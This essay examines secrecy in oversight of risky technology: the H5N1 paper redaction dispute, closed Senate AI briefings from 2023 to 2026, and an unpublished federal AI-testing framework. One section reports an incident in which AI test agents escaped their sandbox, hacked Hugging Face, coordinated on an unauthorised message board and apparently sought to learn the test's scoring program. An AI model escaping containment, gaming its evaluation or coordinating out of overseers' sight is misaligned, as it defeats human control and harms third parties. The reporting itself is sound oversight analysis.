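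In November the members voted unanimously against publishing the papers in full. Paul Keim, the acting chairman, later told the Senate that they had disagreed about what to recommend instead. The majority wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

NIH announced this on December 20. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement along with the other official documents. In January, 22 board members explained their reasons in *Science*. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the choice facing biologists with the one physicists had faced over nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

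The advice was not binding, but *Science*, which had Fouchier's paper, and *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's, both delayed publication. Bruce Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on a written government plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them, which officials said they were working on. On January 20 the two groups and other flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

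### Why selective sharing failed

The redaction plan required a way to give the full papers only to people with a legitimate use for them, such as officials tracking outbreaks in Asia. The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the problem in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. The 22 people it invited included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security, then discussed who should qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how it would send the material and whether the recipients could keep it confidential.

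They concluded that no such system existed and that nobody could build one quickly, since the recipients would be scattered across countries with different laws. Redaction might not have worked either, because both groups had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Many flu researchers had already seen the papers, as the biodefence expert Richard Ebright pointed out in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Export controls were another obstacle. Research intended for open publication is normally exempt, but the exemption can lapse once the scientists agree to keep part of it private, and they may then need a licence to send that part to a foreign colleague.

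WHO's summary lists "a preference, from a public health perspective, for full disclosure" among the meeting's consensus points. But Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. WHO wanted the journals to wait for a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

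### The closed-door meeting of March 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the government reconvened the board on March 29 and 30. The radio network NPR had publicly reported in advance that the meeting would be closed and would include a classified briefing, as KFF Health News' *National Biosecurity Panel To Hold Closed-Door Meeting On Bird Flu Research* (2012) noted.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. "We at Nature are delighted," the journal's editor, Philip Campbell, said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The health secretary and Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted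 the recommendations on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why the board changed its mind

The revised papers contained more data, and Fouchier's made it clearer that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, according to a presentation that June by Amy Patterson (2012), NIH's associate director for science policy. Fouchier had already said at an open meeting in February that early press reports exaggerated the danger, the medical news site MDedge reported. The majority concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets.

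The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as its natural parent. Inglesby, who was not on the board, agreed, noting that it killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into the animals' windpipes, just as wild H5N1 did. Any virologist can now judge this dispute from the published paper, but outsiders could do so only once the information was public and could not be withdrawn.

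The board also had new, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, which persuaded the majority that knowing the mutations could help officials spot dangerous strains. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too slow to use this knowledge, and that the laboratory mutations might distract attention from more important natural ones. CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the board did not say what the new evidence was when it announced its vote. Collins later described the evidence only as "highly pertinent but as yet unpublished", so outsiders could follow the argument about surveillance but not check the data behind it.

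The failure to find a way to share details selectively made redaction harder to justify. In December the board could hope that health officials abroad would still get the full papers, but by March, keeping the details from the public also meant keeping them from countries where people were catching the virus. The majority worried that the United States would appear to be hiding useful health information and that other countries would cooperate less. This fear was realistic, since Indonesia had stopped sharing flu samples in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford, and WHO's members had agreed on new rules for sharing only in 2011. The lack of a way to share selectively was the easiest reason for an outsider to check, because WHO had published its account of why selective sharing would not work. The board still urged the government to build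 a controlled-access system for future cases.

The classified briefing came from representatives of the National Counterterrorism Center and the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. Keim described it in general terms at the Senate hearing. He said it left many board members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. Asked what these were, he mentioned fragile international agreements on flu research.

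Keim believed the briefing had "a great effect" on the members' decisions and said they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". The briefing was classified Secret, and the briefers said their supporting evidence was classified higher, so the board could not examine the data or the assumptions. The congressional leaders who were told about the atomic bomb in 1944 had been in much the same position, although the scientists on the board could evaluate the rest of the case themselves.

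In its written findings, the board mentioned the briefing as something the government had asked members to consider, but attributed none of its conclusions to it. The public learned of the briefing's influence only because the Senate committee held an open hearing four weeks later. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the briefing decided the outcome on Fouchier's paper. If three of the twelve members in the majority had voted the other way, the board would have tied, so the briefing would not have needed to change many votes.

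The intelligence assessment may have been correct. No attack using the published work is publicly known, though this is weak evidence because such an attack was unlikely in any given year. But the analysts and the scientists may not have combined their knowledge well. Kathleen Vogel, a Cornell researcher, found in a 2014 policy brief for International Security, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, that key intelligence units responsible for biological threats had no access to the manuscripts or the board's deliberations during the controversy. She also criticised the board for concentrating on the written papers. Its members did not visit the laboratories or interview the research teams in depth, so they could not tell how much the experiments depended on practical skills that a terrorist would lack. If Vogel is right, some of the people who knew most about terrorists had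 not read the papers, and the scientists who had read them could not see the evidence about terrorists.

### Osterholm's letter and the official reply

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper. On April 12 he sent Patterson a six-page letter and shared it with the rest of the board. He argued that NIH staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter leaked a day later, and Osterholm said he was not the source, according to MDedge. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) is one of the fullest summaries, though it appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes.

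Osterholm thought the organisers cared more about getting the government out of a difficult situation than about weighing risks and benefits, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody who did frontline surveillance of H5N1 spoke, he wrote, so the board could not properly test the claim that the data would help surveillance. He also called the intelligence briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. Among other things, it did not cover irresponsible scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

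Patterson answered on April 25, and *Nature* posted her letter on May 4. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she denied aiming for any outcome except a rigorous discussion. NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21, and she could find no comments on it from Osterholm. He had written that he tried to get certain senior flu experts invited, but she said NIH had received no such suggestions from him. She also said a WHO official and an Agriculture Department official at the meeting had represented surveillance expertise. She was not allowed to discuss details of the intelligence briefing, but many board members had told her they found it "thorough and helpful".

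At the Senate hearing, Keim conceded that the list of speakers was biased. The main speakers were the two researchers, who wanted to publish, and a third scientist who had collaborated with both groups. Keim did not think this had done much harm, because the members were used to questioning other scientists' work and had pressed Fouchier for more than two hours. This is a good answer for the virology but not for the briefing, which by Keim's own account the members could not question in the same way. Fauci said he trusted the director of national intelligence to tell them what they needed to know.

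Old emails could probably settle who had asked for which experts. The argument over the briefing is harder to resolve because people who heard it disagreed about its quality and none of them could publish its contents. The meeting also did not stay entirely secret. Osterholm's leaked letter revealed that Fouchier had told the board about a further finding that was not in his paper.

### The Dutch licence and the new American policy

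Dutch officials also required Fouchier to get a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because they considered this an export of sensitive technology under European Union law. Fouchier replied that the law exempted basic research, and at first said he would publish without a licence. He applied for one in April 2012, and the government granted it on April 27. His medical centre then challenged the requirement in court. It lost in 2013, but two years later an appeals court set the ruling aside without deciding whether scientists in this position need a licence.

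The Dutch system restricted scientists more than the NSABB's advice did, because it could legally stop them from sending a paper abroad. It also gave them a formal decision they could challenge in court. The American request put them under considerable pressure, but it was voluntary, so they had no order to appeal.

On March 29, the day the board's meeting began, the US government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern". It covered research that federal agencies conducted or funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, if the work fell into one of seven categories, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Agencies were to identify these projects early and reduce the risks. If other measures were not enough, an agency could classify the research, withdraw its funding or ask the researchers to redact their papers.

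Keim told the Senate that the policy was part of the context for the board's reversal. He and most others involved thought the review had come far too late, after the researchers had finished their experiments and submitted their papers. Earlier review is better for safety, because officials can change or stop an experiment before anyone has dangerous results to hide. But the public is also less likely to know at that stage that there is anything to argue about.

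The policy asked agencies to report to the president's homeland security adviser, mostly with totals and summaries, and did not require them to publish these reports. Fauci told the Senate that at his institute, 10 of 381 outside grants and contracts qualified as research of concern, seven of them on influenza. Inglesby wanted the government to share more about those ten cases, without identifying the scientists, so that other researchers could learn what had caused concern and how officials had dealt with it.

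## Closed AI briefings in the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's success had made AI a political subject, the Senate began a series of private briefings on it. Congress had already held open hearings on AI that year, and has since held many more hearings, roundtables and briefings, some open and some closed. Only a few of the closed ones are known to have been classified. The others were private because the organisers preferred it, so it is less obvious what the secrecy protected than with the atomic bomb or the bird flu papers.

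### The classified briefing of July 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, organised three AI briefings for all senators that summer. The first covered the current state of the technology, the second national security and the third the future, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*.

Only the second briefing, held on July 11 in a secure room (SCIF) at the Capitol, was classified. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* named four speakers, all from the executive branch: Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence; Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser; and Trey Whitworth, the head of the agency that analyses satellite images. They discussed what AI meant for national security and how the US military could use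 it in attack and defence, according to *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The case for secrecy was ordinary, because the classification system exists to protect information such as military capabilities and intelligence about China.

Little became public after the briefing. Schumer told reporters that what he had learned was "eye-opening" (Fox News, 2023) and called the subject "uncharted territory" (SiliconANGLE, *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence*, 2023). He also said that comprehensive legislation would take months, not years.

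### The nine Insight Forums

Between September 13 and December 6, 2023, Schumer held nine "AI Insight Forums" with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, chose the speakers and invited all their colleagues to listen. More than 150 experts took part in the forums, none of which was classified.

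The first Insight Forum was by far the most famous. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took part alongside union leaders, civil rights groups and a few researchers. According to Miller (2023), *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, an independent account that Tech Policy Press updated throughout the series, more than 65 senators came but were not allowed to ask questions. About 60 per cent of the speakers were prominent people from technology companies.

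Later forums were shorter and drew more varied speakers, but far fewer senators. Five of the fifteen speakers at the workforce forum came from unions. On December 6 the hosts held one forum on catastrophic risks and another on national security. Besides the hosts, Miller lists two senators who attended at least part of the first and five who did so for the second. The national security forum's 21 speakers also came heavily from the technology and defence industries, with only two civil liberties groups and one union represented.

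Schumer thought ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not suit a subject as complex as AI. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him. Reporters could have listened too, but he kept them out because he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum*. He also said that the public would be able to follow some of the later forums, but Miller describes the whole series as private.

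It is hard to tell how much more candid participants were because the forums were closed. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, told reporters after the first forum that the participants had spoken "unvarnished". Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement. But many speakers submitted written statements for publication and repeated their arguments to journalists, so they can't have been hiding much of what they thought. The looser format also had a drawback. People at the forum on high-impact uses of AI told Tech Policy Press that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time, partly because participants could speak more freely than at a hearing.

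Several senators from both parties objected. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent", and Josh Hawley, a Republican, talked to reporters outside the first forum instead of attending. Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, said that Congress had always done its business in public. She was wrong about the history, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had met in closed session, but that committee, unlike the forums, had military secrets to protect.

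### What record the forums left

The hosts later published the speakers' names with links to their written statements. Schumer's office also released his opening and closing remarks for some of the sessions. Closing the fifth session, on elections, Schumer warned that unchecked AI posed serious risks to democracy (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Fifth AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Closing the seventh, on copyright and transparency, he called for protections for creators (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Seventh AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Nobody had a duty of secrecy, so Miller could reconstruct a good deal by interviewing the speakers.

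The Senate released no transcript, which matters most where the speakers disagreed. At the forum on catastrophic risks, Schumer asked all seventeen participants to state, in half a minute or less, how likely AI was to cause a disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said afterwards that several had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. If he was right, senators and the public needed to know this when they weighed the answers. Without a transcript, readers cannot compare the answers with the speakers' employers and have to rely on Russell's memory and judgement.

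Miller counted 22 leaders and experts at the first forum, while the official list has 31 names. The difference seems to be mostly because some organisations sent two people. Nick Clegg, for example, accompanied Zuckerberg from Meta.

### The 2024 roadmap

In December 2023 Schumer said the work would continue with drafting bipartisan legislation, Fortune (2023) reported. In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions in a 31-page roadmap rather than a bill. They mostly encouraged the Senate's regular committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" laws.

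Their most concrete recommendation was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a target they took from an earlier national commission. They also supported a comprehensive privacy law and rules on AI in elections. On safety, they urged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They asked the committees to work out when the law should require such tests before release, but did not propose an answer.

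In a single bullet point of the roadmap, the senators asked the committees to decide when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified. They suggested the handling of Restricted Data, a category from the atomic age, as a model. Unlike ordinary classification, a Restricted Data rule for AI could make a private company's own research secret by law and subject its employees to criminal penalties for discussing it. The bullet point includes no arguments for the proposal and no discussion of how it would affect witnesses.

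The senators also encouraged the executive branch to promptly give Congress the results of its AI studies. Two years later, legislators were still asking to see the government's terms for testing new models.

### Did the closed forums make legislation fail?

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg 2026) makes the best-developed argument that they did. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that criticised the closed format in June 2023, as VentureBeat noted at the time. They wrote the article in November 2026, when Democrats had just won the Senate and were choosing its leader.

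Hickok and Rotenberg point out that bills on deceptive election content, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed forums contributed too, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed.

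The main problem with this argument is that Congress also held public hearings on AI. In the week of the first forum alone, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, the Commerce Committee and the Homeland Security Committee each held one. Many of the bills were public as well. The day before the first forum, a bipartisan group of four senators, including Hawley, introduced a ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill cleared a Senate committee in May 2024, but a Republican senator objected when its supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent that July. Schumer's explanation fits this case better.

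Senators also disagreed about what a law should do. Warren and the Republican Lindsey Graham favoured licences for some technology companies, while Hawley wanted legislation that was not "dictated by tech moguls", according to Communications Daily (2023). AI also falls under many committees, which rarely act together. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an AFP report from September 2026, calls this a deeper obstacle than partisanship.

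Later events also fit poorly with Hickok and Rotenberg's theory. By their own figures, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. By that September, the dangers of AI were front-page news and the texts of several House bills were public, but none of the bills looked close to passing. If public ignorance had been the main obstacle, Congress should have found it easier to act by then.

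Critics of the Senate's closed briefings contrast the United States with the European Union, which adopted an AI law in 2024. But European negotiators settled the final text in private meetings, after years of public debate on published drafts. This suggests that private negotiations don't necessarily prevent a law from passing, though it doesn't refute the narrower complaint that the Senate should have built a public record first.

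The forums may have done more harm through delay than through secrecy. They took up the autumn of 2023, and the hosts needed another five months to publish the roadmap. The work formally passed to the committees only then, in an election year. Open forums on the same schedule would have caused the same delay, so secrecy was probably a minor cause of the failure. Hickok and Rotenberg have a stronger case when they complain that executives got privileged access to senators and that outsiders could not assess the executives' claims.

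### Company briefings in the spring of 2026

By 2026, AI companies were visiting Congress regularly. The meetings below differed considerably in who controlled them and how much became public.

| Meeting in 2026 | Who chose the speakers | Classified? | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: Jack Clark of Anthropic with House members | Apparently the committee | No sign of it | The main topics |
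| April: OpenAI and Anthropic with House staff | Apparently the companies | Yes | An aide's general description |
| July: Sam Altman of OpenAI with lawmakers | OpenAI | No sign of it | Altman's remarks to reporters |
| September: three outside experts with senators | Senator Bernie Sanders | No | The guest list and purpose, in advance |
| September: Schumer's proposed briefing for all senators | Presumably the administration | It would be | The demand, but no sign of a briefing by early October |

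Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties. They discussed how rivals can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders, according to Thomas (2026), who relied partly on reporting by Axios. At the time, Anthropic was suing the government over a Pentagon decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Thomas wrote that the members spent little time on the dispute. A public transcript would have been useful for checking this, because Anthropic had a large legal and commercial stake in its standing with Congress.

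In April OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same committee's staff in separate classified sessions on their newest models and what these meant for cybersecurity. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber only in stages. According to A News, a Turkish outlet relaying Axios, an aide called the sessions "proactive engagement" and said they also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

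It is unclear to outsiders why these sessions needed to be classified, since a company's own research normally is not. The staff may have heard about government tests, weaknesses in particular power or water systems, or intelligence about China, any of which could justify it. Or the companies may simply have found a classified setting convenient for commercially sensitive material.

In the same month, members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed many of the same worries at a roundtable covered by AP, which named eight members and reported what each had said. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Voters could judge the members' questions and the experts' answers without anyone having to reveal how to attack a power station.

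### Altman's visit and the Hugging Face incident

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of public affairs, announced that Altman planned to brief the administration and legislators in July on the company's next family of models, including their effects on work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). By the time Altman arrived, a security failure had overshadowed the new models.

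OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but between July 11 and 13 some got out, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where developers store and share models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

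Altman met legislators in private and then took questions from reporters. One asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems too. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied. When asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on, according to the Free Press Journal. This exchange is more informative than anything known from the private meetings, but his answer was incomplete, and reporters cannot compel a better one.

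On August 26, OpenAI gave a fuller account in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published reports. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

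Publication allowed other researchers to compare these findings with their own evidence. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, wrote that six research groups reported in early September that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. This finding bears directly on the question Altman had left open, although passing messages through a site does not necessarily mean hacking it. Stan also wrote that OpenAI's models had hijacked a German wiki for two months.

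The reports were limited, since outside investigators presumably depended on OpenAI for the agents' internal records, and a company that publishes voluntarily can decide what to leave out. Still, three detailed reports on a serious cyberattack appeared within about six weeks of the attack, which makes it harder to argue that Congress can discuss such incidents only in private.

### Sanders's private briefing

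Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who wanted to pause AI development, invited all senators to a private briefing on September 16, from 4 to 5 p.m. He chose three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

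In a letter to colleagues, Sanders promised a discussion of the incident and of the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). He also pointed to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of not taking those dangers seriously.

Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This reversed the imbalance of Schumer's first forum. Hinton and Tegmark were both well known for urging caution, and senators who wanted the opposing case would have had to find it elsewhere. This was arguably a reasonable correction, since company executives had plenty of other access to Congress. But because the event was private, outsiders could not see whether the senators pressed the speakers on weak points.

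The secrecy protected little information. Sanders did not present the briefing as classified, all three speakers had made their views public, and Cotra's investigation was already in print. Privacy may have let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, which helps people who have to learn a technical subject quickly. It also meant that senators who heard the warnings did not have to explain in public why they had done nothing about them.

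### Schumer's demand for a classified briefing

On September 14, 2026, Schumer, by then the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a local news report from his home state, he wanted the administration to explain how it was testing frontier models (the most capable AI systems) before release, what it was doing to keep advanced chips and other technology from China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids, water systems and elections against attacks that used AI.

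In his statement, he did not give a date or name any officials who would attend. As minority leader, he could not schedule the administration's witnesses himself. In 2023, by contrast, he led the majority and the president was from his party.

The briefing had probably not taken place by early October. There is no public sign that it had, and a meeting for a hundred senators is hard to hide. In 2023 the press knew the time, place and speakers in advance. On October 6, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were pressing officials about industry influence on the testing framework, the government's still-unpublished terms for examining new models. Altman had reportedly seen a proposed version in July. Gold's report doesn't rule out an earlier secret briefing, since senators could have learned about the framework there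 and still wanted it published.

Some of Schumer's questions needed more secrecy than others. Weak points in hospital networks are a good subject for a classified briefing. But the rules under which the government tests commercial products are not obviously secret, and Schumer risked accepting that they should be when he asked for a classified briefing on them. Legislators in the minority often have to take whatever access they can get, and two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, took a similar risk in October. They asked for a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI chatbots while saying that Americans had "a right to know" about it, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

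### How a secret briefing limits the people who receive it

The classic example is from July 17, 2003, when Vice President Dick Cheney and senior intelligence officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, along with the committee's chairman and the two leaders of its House counterpart. The briefing covered a surveillance programme in which the National Security Agency intercepted some communications of people in the United States without court warrants.

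Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the security restrictions kept him from consulting his staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so that he could later prove he had raised concerns.

His difficulty is easiest to see by going through what a senator would normally do:

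- **Check the facts.** He could not ask an engineer how the system worked or how many innocent people's calls it would collect.
- **Check the law.** He could not ask a lawyer whether the president had the power to bypass the courts.
- **Persuade colleagues.** Most members of his own committee did not know about the programme, so he could not ask them to investigate it or cut its budget.
- **Tell the public.** If he had read the details aloud in the Senate, the Speech or Debate Clause would have protected him from prosecution, as it did Senator Gravel. But the Senate could have punished him, and he would have exposed a programme that he did not yet understand well enough to judge.

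The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. President Bush defended it partly by saying that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Rockefeller then released his letter. An underrated danger of secret briefings is that officials can later cite them as evidence of oversight, even if the legislators had no practical way to object.

Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman who had attended the same briefing, said senators had significant tools for influencing the executive branch and accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness". Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller could have kept demanding access for his staff, or delayed nominations and other business until he got it. But most of a senator's power depends on persuading other people, and Rockefeller could not tell them what the issue was.

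A briefing for all senators, like the one in July 2023, removes part of this problem because colleagues can talk to one another in a secure room. It does not give them independent expertise, so they still need cleared staff who understand the technology. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate offices could use ordinary chatbots but were not authorised to use the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate. Without access to these tools, they would have had trouble testing an official's claims about them even in an unclassified meeting.

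A classified briefing can also make legislators more cautious about discussing facts that are already public. A senator could freely quote figures she had read in METR's report, but if she had heard the same figures from an intelligence official, she would have to remember which source they came from and avoid confirming anything that only the official had told her.

Members may still say in general terms whether a briefing was useful. After a classified Pentagon session on defence strategy in September 2026, Republican Kevin Cramer described it as "dodge and punt", while fellow Republican Jim Banks said it had answered all his questions, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, refused to say whether he was satisfied because the session was classified. Voters could not examine the answers the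 senators disagreed about.

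## The unpublished US framework for testing AI models, 2026

The testing rules that Schumer wanted explained in September 2026 are seven pages long. Officials had finished them by the start of August and gone through them with a group of AI companies, but would not publish them. As far as outsiders can tell, the rules set out terms of cooperation between companies and the government and contain nothing like instructions for building a weapon.

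### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken the country's lead in technology, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process would test a model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The framework would let developers show such models to the government before releasing them. The departments of the Treasury, Defense (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA) were to lead the work. They had to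 consult the White House's cyber director and science adviser, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST.

The order describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the cyber director and other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
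4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer for it. The order does not mention a pass mark or require anyone to publish results. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

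The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director of the NSA has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. Since the standard is secret, no outsider can check whether two similar models were treated the same. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret standard with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems by risk are public.

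Before this order, NIST had agreements to examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those agreements did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What came out in August, and what did not

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the benchmarking but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. The official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

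Company representatives reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. Some details leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art".

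OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also commented jointly on a draft. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which relied on Politico's reporting. The concession may well have been sensible, but three large companies obtained it in private, and smaller laboratories couldn't read the resulting framework. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

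It is also not public whether the 30-day review covers anything beyond cyber capabilities, such as biological weapons. The order bases the threshold on cyber capabilities alone. However, the Commerce Department's testing centre has arranged to examine unreleased models with safeguards reduced or removed, to assess their capabilities and national security risks more generally, according to the Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. Testing a model this way shows what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

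By November the government had still not disclosed:

- the tests, the threshold or the definition of a covered model
- which companies had taken part, and with which models
- who the trusted partners were
- what the reviewers had found, and whether any company had changed or delayed a model as a result
- what happens if the government objects to a release

Some information has come from companies. In early September Altman announced that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the companies nor the administration had to release results or reveal who had participated. Altman's remark is weak evidence about the quality of the review, since a company has reason to speak well of a process its model has just been through.

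### Is the process voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the process the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. Its argument draws on events outside the framework. By early July, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter, covered in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, that the restriction applied to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They added that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talking to the administration.

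A company that had watched this happen might reasonably doubt that it could refuse a review without consequences. But the order disclaims any licensing power, and a company can choose to cooperate because it thinks doing so is in its interest. The framework could help settle the question, because it might set out what the government does when a developer declines a review or when reviewers find something alarming.

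### Requests from senators and outside groups

The five senators wrote on August 3, the day of the White House's announcement. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy on restricting advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary", within 30 days. Part of their case for publication was that unpredictable American restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. A foreign hospital or bank that can't tell when Washington might cut off its software has a reason to buy elsewhere.

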